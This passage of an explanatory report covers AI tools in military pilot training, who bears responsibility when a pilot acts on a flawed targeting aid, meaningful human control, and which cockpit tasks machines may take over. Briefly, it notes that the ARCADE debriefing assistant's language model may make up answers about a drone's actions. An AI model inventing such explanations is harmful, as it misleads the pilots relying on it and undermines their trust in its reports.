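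The newest course, Future of Undergraduate Pilot Training, takes almost the opposite approach to Pilot Training Next by adding real flying at the start. Students go to civilian schools first and begin military training with about 120 flight hours, up from about 30, according to Ryan. In September 2026 the Air Force was on track to graduate 1,500 pilots in the year, a target it had long missed. It produced 1,276 in 2022, according to Lara.

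The extra 90 hours should give beginners more practice at landing, using the radio and coping with weather, so they can concentrate more on what the military instructor teaches. Civilian schools also supply instructors and aircraft that the Air Force lacks. The larger number of graduates is therefore good evidence that a shortage of places was limiting output. It is weak evidence about AI, because the main change is more flying with human instructors.

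It is too early to know how good these pilots will become. Most of those who go to fighters will not be ready to lead formations until about 2029 or 2030. Failure rates and the number of extra lessons in fighter training will provide earlier evidence. Meanwhile, each additional fighter graduate needs a flight lead to fly with, and faster courses do not produce more flight leads.

### Performing with a tool and learning from it

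Benitez says there is a lot of truth in stories of a lieutenant in an F-35 "being able to hold his own" in a Red Flag exercise. The aircraft's fused display is part of the reason. The lieutenant's success shows how well he flies with the display, but not what he has learned from it.

A tool can affect both a pilot's performance while using it and the skill the pilot gains from training with it. Let *A* be a pilot's performance with the tool on, and *U* the same pilot's performance with it off after months of training with it. Let *C* be the unaided performance of a similar pilot who trained for those months without the tool. *A* − *C* measures how much the tool helps while it is on, and *U* − *C* measures its effect on the pilot's own skill. The first can be large and positive while the second is negative.

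If pilots no longer need a skill, only the first number matters. But a lieutenant may have to judge contacts without the aid, and later explain to a new wingman why a judgement was wrong.

The clearest experiment on the two effects comes from school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils one of three kinds of help with practice problems, then tested them without AI. One group had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another had a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers and avoided giving away answers. The third had only books and notes.

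| Tool | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Later exam score, without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils had simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, so pilots' own opinions would be a poor test of whether a tool has taught them anything. The tutoring version's hints prevented the harm but produced no clear gain in the exam.

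Adults learning a professional skill can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), researchers working with the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while those without one averaged 67 per cent. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations generally scored better than those who had the assistant write the code.

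Other AI tutors have helped students learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared one with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course, where 194 students each tried both. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, usually in less time. The teachers had written solutions for it and designed it to guide students through them one step at a time. The test came straight after the lesson, though, so it doesn't show what the students remembered months later.

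An experiment with medical students is closer to flying because it involved hand movements in a simulator. Ali Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) had 70 students practise removing a virtual brain tumour. After each attempt, software compared some students' movements with those of experts and told the students what to change. These students scored higher on automated measures of skill than those taught remotely by human experts and those who had no feedback. Human raters saw no clear difference between the students taught by software and those taught by experts.

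A later analysis of the same kind of training found that students taught by the software had become more careful, as intended, but also slower and less efficient at removing the tumour. They had learned what the software scored, so flight-training software that scored only smoothness and accuracy could likewise produce pilots who react too slowly.

One study has tested AI instruction on student pilots. Tremblay-Verreault reports that Ryan Guthridge's research at the University of North Dakota (2022) compared AI-led and instructor-led practice in virtual-reality simulators before real flying. Researchers usually measure the value of such practice with a transfer ratio:

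(flight hours needed without simulator practice − flight hours needed after it) ÷ simulator hours

If ten simulator hours reduce the flying needed to learn a skill from 50 hours to 44, the ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is 0.6. In Guthridge's study, students taught by AI and those taught by instructors transferred their skills about equally well. The study was the right kind of test because the students had to use their skills in a real aircraft. But it covered early flying lessons, in which an instructor can say exactly what a correct manoeuvre looks like.

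In air combat, the correct answer is often unclear even afterwards. The experiments on tutoring therefore apply best to procedures, aircraft systems and basic manoeuvres. They apply less well to tactical judgement, which pilots develop over years against opponents who try to surprise them.

### AI instructors and debriefing tools

The Air Force is developing several teaching tools, mostly at an early stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Developing AI Chatbot for Student Pilots* describes "IP GPT" (IP stands for instructor pilot), which is meant to answer questions using only aviation manuals, regulations and Air Force procedures. Lieutenant Colonel Seth Hoffman, whose unit, Detachment 24, once ran Pilot Training Next, thought it could be ready in as little as six months if the service resolved its security concerns. The article describes no trial with students.

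In this form, IP GPT is a quick way to look things up. A student who asks it for the engine-failure procedure may put less effort into memorising the steps, but there is no time to ask when an engine fails in flight. IP GPT would teach more if it asked the student for the steps first and then corrected the answer.

Hoffman also wants software that grades flying. A student might enter a loop at 500 knots with a 4G pull, and the software would compare the manoeuvre with the manual. This is closer to the surgical tutor than to the ordinary chatbot, because the student still does the work and gets feedback afterwards. Grading software would also help the Air Force move students on when they have mastered a skill instead of on a fixed date. Shephard Media's *How the US Air Force plans to use artificial intelligence* describes this as a plan. To find out whether it works, the Air Force would have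 to compare how students trained each way perform in the next aircraft they fly.

AI can also help instructors. Colonel Brian Muto, who directs the Air Force centre behind IP GPT, wants software to help them prepare lessons and decide what to teach after a flight. Rose Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with 900 tutors and 1,800 schoolchildren, giving some tutors AI suggestions about what to say next. Pupils of the tutors who received suggestions were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and nine points more likely if their tutor had a lower rating.

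This result is encouraging for air forces that have lost experienced instructors, as Canada's has, according to Tremblay-Verreault. It also supports a version of the argument that AI can equalise experience, with better evidence than there is for combat aids, because the weaker tutors improved most and the pupils did the learning themselves. But the evidence came from online mathematics lessons, where a tutor has time to read a suggestion, while a flight instructor sometimes has only a second or two to take the controls.

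Tanker crews may also get automated feedback. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*, reports that the Air Force wants AI to analyse video from cameras on its tankers and give crews a quick review of each refuelling. This is still a goal, so its effect on learning is unmeasured. Refuelling is a promising task for such feedback because crews repeat it often and the cameras can record much of what goes wrong.

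The debriefing assistant ARCADE is further along in development. Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it for the Air Force unit that experiments with collaborative combat aircraft, and delivered a prototype for user testing. ARCADE analyses the mission plan and flight data so that pilots can ask it about the drone's actions, such as why it turned away from a target, as they would ask a human pilot. The laboratory expects it to save time in debriefs that involve dozens of such questions, but has not reported whether pilots fly better afterwards. It also acknowledges that the language model may make up answers, which would teach pilots something false about the drone.

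Saving time in training is valuable. O'Mara says that practice fights between four aircraft and four or more opponents can stretch the working day past 12 hours, so pilots reach the most important lessons when they are tired and hungry. Benitez recalls that digital recording gave his F-15E formation 32 screens of data to review, yet shortened the debrief because instructors could go straight to the relevant moment.

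Penney worries that pilots may lose something if software gives them a finished reconstruction of a fight. Her generation used software too, but still learned to draw the aircraft's turns by hand, because instructors thought it trained pilots to recognise a developing mistake in the air. O'Mara agrees she may be partly right, but wants evidence. A squadron could have half its wingmen reconstruct each fight themselves before seeing the software's version, while the other half saw that version immediately. A month later, both groups would fly an unfamiliar fight and explain, without the software, where it had gone wrong.

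## Who is responsible when a pilot acts on a machine's advice?

A wingman who shoots the wrong aircraft in a practice fight explains the mistake in the debrief. In war, the same mistake kills people, and the wingman has to explain it to an inquiry. If the wingman fired because a decision aid was wrong, investigators must also decide who outside the cockpit may be responsible.

In an invented case, a wingman four months out of training is on night patrol with a flight lead near a disputed border. Radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away, coming towards them, and the decision aid labels it hostile. The wingman sends an electronic friend-or-foe query, gets no reply, and calls the flight lead, who sees the same label and clears the shot. The missile kills the four crew of a civilian cargo plane. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it to others, had failed, and its captain had left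 the planned route to avoid a thunderstorm. The recordings used to train the software included almost no civilian aircraft flying off route without a working transponder.

### What each person could have done

The inquiry will probably start with the wingman, who fired. The law of war requires people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The unanswered query was weak evidence, because a civilian aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't answer either. An unanswered query also misled the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. The inquiry could fairly ask why the wingman didn't call the air battle manager, who might have had the cargo plane's flight plan, but it would be unfair to blame the wingman for a gap in the training data that nobody had mentioned. An honest mistake is not usually a war crime, although a military court can still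 punish negligence.

The flight lead had the authority to refuse the shot and more practice at judging such requests. Two pilots agreed that the aircraft was hostile, but both relied on the same software. An aid that is wrong one time in 20 is wrong just as often when it is shown on two displays, whereas two independent aids with that error rate would both be wrong one time in 400.

Pilots have given each other false confirmation without any AI. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people. The flight lead mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft, and the lead took this as confirmation. The crew of an American radar plane knew that Black Hawks were in the area but gave no warning. The Air Force charged the wingman but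 dropped the case. It court-martialled only one person, an air battle manager on the radar plane, and the court acquitted him.

The commander who approved the aid decided which missions pilots could use it on and what evidence they needed before firing. Hurley (2026), an F-15 instructor pilot, argues in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* that planners should set such limits before a mission. They might, for example, let a collaborative combat aircraft supply sensor data to help identify a contact, but leave the hostile declaration and the clearance to fire to people. This rule is sensible, but the two pilots in the cargo-plane case would have obeyed it, because one person declared the aircraft hostile and another cleared the shot. The commander also needed a rule about evidence, such as requiring evidence from a source other than the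 aid before anyone fired on an aircraft that was not behaving aggressively.

Testers should have tried the aid on civilian aircraft with failed transponders, or told the commander that they hadn't. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems once they were in service. Some projects were at an early stage, so these answers may improve. Monitoring would have mattered here because a squadron that recorded every label might have noticed the aid marking airliners as hostile on training flights.

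A manufacturer's responsibility depends partly on what dangers it knew of and whether it told the Air Force, but American courts have made it hard for victims to sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that military contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. Families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis system, but an appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

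A manufacturer may also have little control over an aid once it is in service. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. This makes military sense because pilots need to know that their software will keep working. But a company that discovers a dangerous fault can then only warn the government and offer a correction, so the government takes on more of the responsibility for acting on the warning.

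### The responsibility gap and misplaced blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. A machine's operator or manufacturer is normally held responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle, so it would be unjust to blame them for it.

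Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer can reply that the users knew it might act unpredictably, and the commanding officer can reply that the order did not determine which target the machine chose. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

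One reply is that commanders have always delegated force to people whose actions they cannot fully predict. In 2013 Marcus Schulzke argued that commanders and developers can share responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions because they decide what it may do and where. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into crowded airspace acts recklessly, even if nobody could have predicted which aircraft it would hit.

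Command responsibility has two meanings that are easily confused. In criminal law, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. This rule doesn't apply when a machine errs or a wingman makes an honest mistake, because neither has committed a crime. Under the broader military custom, commanders answer for whatever their units do. After two American destroyers hit merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 sailors, the Navy removed both captains and the admiral in charge of their fleet. One captain had been asleep in his cabin, and the other's crew had lost track of which touchscreen console was steering the ship.

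The custom closes part of the gap because officers accept these terms when they take command. It works less well when nobody can say what a commander approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, and the drones search for individual tanks. If they then carry out an unlawful attack, it is unclear whether the original approval makes the commander responsible.

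The cargo-plane case differs from Matthias's and Sparrow's because a human chose to fire. The greater danger is that the inquiry will blame the wingman for too much. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system's accident absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples was the crash of Air France 447.

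Operators can still deserve blame under Elish's argument. If the wingman had skipped the friend-or-foe query out of laziness, some of the blame would be fair. To check that it is blaming the right person, the inquiry can ask whether another competent wingman with the same training, display and time would probably have fired too. If so, punishing this one will not prevent the next accident.

### What meaningful human control requires

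In 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in 2018 with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

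The aid in the cargo-plane case fails both conditions. A thunderstorm on the planned route is a good reason to doubt that an off-course aircraft is hostile, but the software did not account for the weather. The developers knew the training data and the wingman knew the tactical situation, but neither knew enough about the other's part to see the danger.

Pressing a button gives a pilot little control unless the pilot also has information, time, understanding and the power to refuse. The information must include the evidence behind the software's label, and some of it must come from sources the software has not used. Otherwise the pilot can only agree with the software or guess that it is wrong.

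Time is easier to measure. If the two aircraft approach each other at 500 metres a second and an enemy could fire from 40 kilometres, a wingman who makes first contact at 60 kilometres has 40 seconds. Suppose the electronic query takes five seconds, the call to the flight lead ten, and the call to the air battle manager 20. The wingman can make all three checks and have five seconds left to think. But if the aid takes 15 seconds to produce its label, only 25 remain, and the first two checks leave too little time to call the battle manager. The wingman's failure to make that call would then be due more to the aid's delay than to carelessness.

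To understand the aid, a pilot has to know when its label is likely to be wrong. Hurley treats this understanding as one of three conditions for responsible use, along with the complexity of the system and the circumstances in which it operates. Training could have shown the wingman several silent civilian aircraft that the aid labelled hostile. At night with 40 seconds left, that would have been much more useful than a sentence in the manual about "reduced performance against non-cooperative contacts".

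Pilots also need to be able to reject the aid's advice without unreasonable consequences for the mission or their careers. A wingman who turns away gains time but may leave a tanker exposed. If commanders question every pilot who ignores a hostile label and never question those who follow one, pilots will learn that following the label is safer for their careers. A squadron could check for this by counting how often its pilots reject the aid's labels. If they rejected none of the last thousand, either the aid is extremely good or their approval has become a formality.

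### The rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. Its current published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers armed platforms operated by people on board, so it applies to crewed fighters as well as drones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that people who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

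The directive has no agreed measure of an appropriate level of human judgement. Just Security notes that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right amount depends on the situation. It considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase did not appear in the policy. Developers of autonomous weapons must instead pass a review by senior officials, unless an exemption applies.

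The aid in the cargo-plane case would probably not need that review. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The wingman formally selected the cargo plane, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous, even though the software largely made the selection. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. That would bring aids like this one closer to the rules for autonomous weapons, but the definition would have to distinguish a label marking an aircraft as hostile from an ordinary map display.

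The directive's wording on accidents also fits the case awkwardly. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an "unintended engagement" partly as damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". The wingman intended to hit that aircraft, though without intending to hit a civilian one. A sensible reading would still count the mistake as an unintended engagement, since the rule is meant to prevent such harm.

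Outsiders cannot easily check how the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not say which weapons had gone through it. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability and other risks.

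The White House memorandum, signed in June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by late November, though it may have issued one unannounced. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for the obligations in its section on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but it contains no specific rule for a mistaken attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official's view that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command, which leaves open how an inquiry should divide it between them.

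American targeting doctrine is moving towards greater autonomy. The military revised the doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The chapter calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future.

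Britain's Ministry of Defence published principles for military AI in 2022. They require clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. They also require the people who work with a system to understand it well enough for their role. The ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into instructions for staff and required defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

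The British principles suit the cargo-plane case better in one respect, because they cover AI systems in general, not only weapons. An inquiry could ask who was responsible for the aid at each stage and whether pilots had been taught enough about it to use it. However, their term "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American standard. Neither policy sets a minimum time for a pilot to consider a label or requires evidence from an independent source.

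International rules are less developed. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and the convention makes decisions by consensus. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

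Existing law still applies while talks on an autonomous weapons treaty continue, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. But the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A wingman who pulls the trigger is intervening, so even a strong treaty might not cover the decision aid whose advice the wingman followed.

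### Should the better decision-maker decide?

Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, said at a discussion in July 2026 that AI should decide whom to kill when it does that better than a person, adding, "But you got to be confident of that." Military Times reports that he wanted the machine to be better than a human at their best, and the service to verify that the machine followed specific rules. His reasons were that people make mistakes and that fear and other emotions can affect armed people.

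Hurley takes the opposing view that machines may inform judgement but cannot take over accountability. He wants humans to remain "the central source of capability, judgment, and responsibility" in military systems. He prefers "augmentation" to "human-machine teaming" because a team suggests shared responsibility, and he wants people to keep all of it. He thinks better machines increase the burden on the operator, who may also suffer moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow acting against one's deepest beliefs.

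Kendall and Hurley agree on more than their language suggests, because a commander can let a machine choose targets and still answer for the decision to use it. They disagree about whether a human should still make the hostile declaration once a machine is better at it. Suppose wingmen misidentify four aircraft in every 1,000 and the machine one. Leaving the decision to wingmen would then lead to the loss of three more innocent aircraft for every 1,000 contacts.

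Hurley's side needs to explain why human judgement is worth the extra mistakes. One answer is that people adapt better to surprises. If so, they should make fewer mistakes than the machine in a test with enough surprises. The moral disagreement would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes in a fair test. Someone who thinks a killing must rest on a judgement that a person made, and can later explain, will accept some extra mistakes to preserve it. Kendall's supporters can reply that the people those mistakes put at risk, such as the crew of a cargo plane, would care more about surviving than about whether a human could explain the decision.

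Kendall's condition is also harder to meet than his examples suggest. He imagined AI becoming perfect at telling which pop-up targets to shoot on a rifle range, where the designers already know the right answer. He also said many people would rather meet a robot than a police officer at a traffic stop, because engineers can program a robot never to shoot. But a fighter guarding a tanker cannot always hold its fire safely. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine misidentifies fewer than one aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 correct identifications in a row, under conditions like those of the war in which it will be used.

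### A senior's picture without a senior's authority

The argument that AI can make up for missing experience is about information and skill. But a flight lead also has the authority to clear a shot, which no display can give a wingman, and years of practice in explaining such decisions to other pilots.

However, if a better picture lets wingmen identify aircraft as accurately as flight leads, commanders may let them fire without waiting for clearance. In the cargo-plane case, that would save ten seconds, which might be enough to survive a real attack. It would also remove the person best placed to say "wait" from the decision and leave the most junior officer solely responsible for the shot.

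The aid can shift blame to junior pilots even if the formal rules stay the same. Investigators usually judge a decision by what the person knew or could have known at the time. Before the aid, they might have excused a new wingman for misreading a confusing radar picture. With the aid, the flight lead can say that the wingman had all the information a senior pilot would have had, and investigators may then expect a senior pilot's judgement, even though the wingman may not know which parts of that information to doubt.

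A pilot also needs standing to refuse the aid's advice. A flight lead with 1,500 hours who ignores a hostile label can point to past decisions that turned out well, but a wingman who ignores one is disagreeing with software that the commander approved, and perhaps with the flight lead too. The Black Hawk case shows that higher rank doesn't solve this by itself. The wingman who answered "tally two" was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, but he did not stop his flight lead, a captain who was in charge of that formation.

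Squadrons can have junior pilots practice answering for their decisions before they have to do so in war. In a simulator, an aid could label a series of aircraft as hostile, some of them wrongly. A wingman would accept or reject each label, then defend the choice to a flight lead who doesn't yet know which labels were wrong. Citing the aid would not be enough, even when it was right. The wingman would have to explain what other evidence there was and what would have justified waiting. A commander could use these answers, as well as the wingmen's scores, to decide who was ready to fire without clearance.

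## Which tasks must stay with a human?

Commanders can decide task by task whether a machine may act without a pilot, just as they decide which wingmen may fire without clearance. Six tests help them decide.

Whether a task must stay with a human depends partly on the time available. A pilot dodging a missile may have five seconds, while a flight lead who is thinking of turning back may have several minutes. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A pilot can undo a change in where the radar points, but not a missile hit on an aircraft.

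A task is easier to hand over to a machine if engineers can describe the task's limits and test the machine everywhere within them. O'Mara says on the Mitchell Institute podcast that tight limits on a machine's decisions make it easier to trust. Engineers can set such limits for height above the ground, but not for an enemy's intentions. Humans should also keep more of the task when they have information the machine lacks, such as a radio call about a damaged aircraft on its way home.

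An enemy may be able to cut the link between the machine and a human on the ground or in another aircraft. Law or policy may also require a human, however capable the machine is.

These tests can conflict. If a decision is due within five seconds, a pilot can't make it on the spot, but the machine won't necessarily make it well. The commander has to decide in advance whether to let the machine act within set limits or forgo the action.

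### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The clearest case for machine authority is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Pilots fly working aircraft into the ground when they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that these crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses but 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The share of deaths is higher because a pilot who doesn't know the ground is close has no reason to eject.

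Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that uses a jet's precise position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the jet will hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5G. It works in the background and needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

A rough calculation shows how late it can act. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. If rolling level takes one second, that costs 125 metres. In a 5G pull, about 4G bends the flight path upwards after allowing for gravity, so the jet follows a curve with a radius of roughly 1,600 metres:

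*r* = *v*² ÷ 4*g* = 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 m

The jet loses another 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 214 metres before it stops descending. The system could therefore wait until the jet was about 340 metres above flat ground (less than three seconds from impact), plus a safety margin.

If engineers made the system act five seconds earlier, it would take over at about 965 metres, but a pilot diving to attack a target may intend to go lower than that. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter squadrons, has a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Waiting also means the software doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is conscious, because an alert pilot would almost always have pulled up by then.

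Early versions sometimes acted too soon. *Teaming Up With AI* (Seck, 2023) describes false alarms and "nuisance pull-ups" that led some pilots to switch the system off. Engineers improved it, and commanders made pilots use it. One pilot told Scheff and colleagues that crews often disable other equipment that gives many false alarms in a particular environment, so a system that acts too readily may be off when the pilot needs it.

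Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to roll his jet upright and pull up, and he came round in time to pull harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count has a date, which may explain the difference. These figures are much stronger evidence than most claims about lives saved by software, because investigators can see from the recorded flight path how close the jet was to the ground and what the pilot was doing. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions is an estimate of future performance.

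Engineers have since developed a version for avoiding collisions between aircraft. This is harder than avoiding terrain because the other aircraft can turn.

### Why this doesn't extend to weapons

Releasing a weapon can be just as urgent as pulling up, but a mistaken release does far more harm. Let *p* be the chance that an action is needed, *L* the harm of failing to act when it is, and *C* the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting does less harm on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

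*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

A machine can be reliable enough to decide when to pull up to avoid a crash, but far too unreliable to decide when to shoot. If a needless pull-up does a thousandth of the harm of a crash, pulling up is worthwhile when the chance of a crash is above about 0.1 per cent. But if a pilot may have to shoot to save their own life, and the other aircraft could be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the pilot should be more than 99.5 per cent sure that it is hostile, counting every life equally. These numbers are invented, and the second example leaves out the tanker or city that the pilot may be defending.

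Engineers can also map the ground in advance and test the software against the map, whereas an enemy can use disguise and change tactics after the tests. Hayhurst and colleagues quote a Chinese military strategy for electronic warfare, "hide the real and inject the false". They ask how engineers could train a machine to treat its inputs as possibly false, and point out that an enemy could learn to fool any standard test for deception.

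Auto GCAS steers an aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent, which the pilot would almost certainly choose to do. The decision to fire a weapon, however, often depends on the purpose of the mission and on who else may be nearby. Law and policy also treat the two actions differently, and the Air Force says that a human decides when a collaborative combat aircraft releases a weapon.

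The decision *not* to fire is a better parallel. A drone could check for friendly aircraft near the target and block a weapon release that a pilot had ordered. A wrong block might get the pilot killed, so the pilot would need an override, but a machine that could only block releases could not start an attack by mistake.

### What a second pilot contributes

Airlines offer better evidence than air forces about what happens when a person leaves the cockpit. Manufacturers have proposed having one pilot fly the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. European rules now require two pilots on all passenger jets.

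Pilots are already allowed to take turns napping for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for about two and a half hours. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines a large survey of pilots, reviews of earlier research, and experiments in two airliner simulators.

A second pilot notices when the first can no longer fly. In a 1971 study in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that can detect every form of incapacitation. A camera can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but a colleague may also notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an illogical action, and can ask what is wrong. Software that looks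 for odd control inputs gets little data during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

Fatigue makes this more important. In one of the experiments, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The sleeping pilot is also a poor substitute for one who is awake, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot without oxygen would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask before becoming unable to act.

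The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the facts, options and risks together. This is a single case, but almost all participants in that experiment raised concerns about the missing cross-check. Rutten and colleagues say software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no existing technology or procedure that makes up for the lack of a colleague's check in general.

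Some results were more favourable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short one pilot's rest. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so this didn't test one pilot alone. Pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had less work to do than those who waited, which suggests a clear rule about when to ask for help could reduce the risk.

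EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the arrangement was as safe as two pilots. This does not show that the arrangement is unsafe, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were planning. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. It wants airlines to start by proving, with two pilots aboard, a "smart cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload.

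Regulators are still preparing for more automation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving towards AI requirements for each area of aviation. But in the United States, the FAA withdrew exemptions from 29 September 2026 that had let one pilot fly several models of Cessna Citation business jet certified for two pilots, according to Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. That decision concerns existing aircraft, so it is little evidence of what future software could do.

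Machines can already land some aircraft in an emergency. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) describes a twin-engine King Air that lost cabin pressure in Colorado. Its autoland system switched itself on, and the pilots, who were conscious, chose to let it land the aircraft. This is good evidence that automation can serve as a last resort, but choosing a runway and landing on it is a much narrower task than handling every problem that might arise on a long flight.

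### A tanker with one pilot

The US Air Force has tried flying the KC-46 tanker without a co-pilot. Its normal crew is two pilots and a boom operator, who steers the refuelling pipe into the other aircraft. Air Force Times' *KC-46 tanker test puts fuel boom operator not copilot in cockpit* (2022) explains that a smaller crew would put fewer people at risk in an attack and let crews take turns on long missions. The Air Force said smaller crews would not be the norm.

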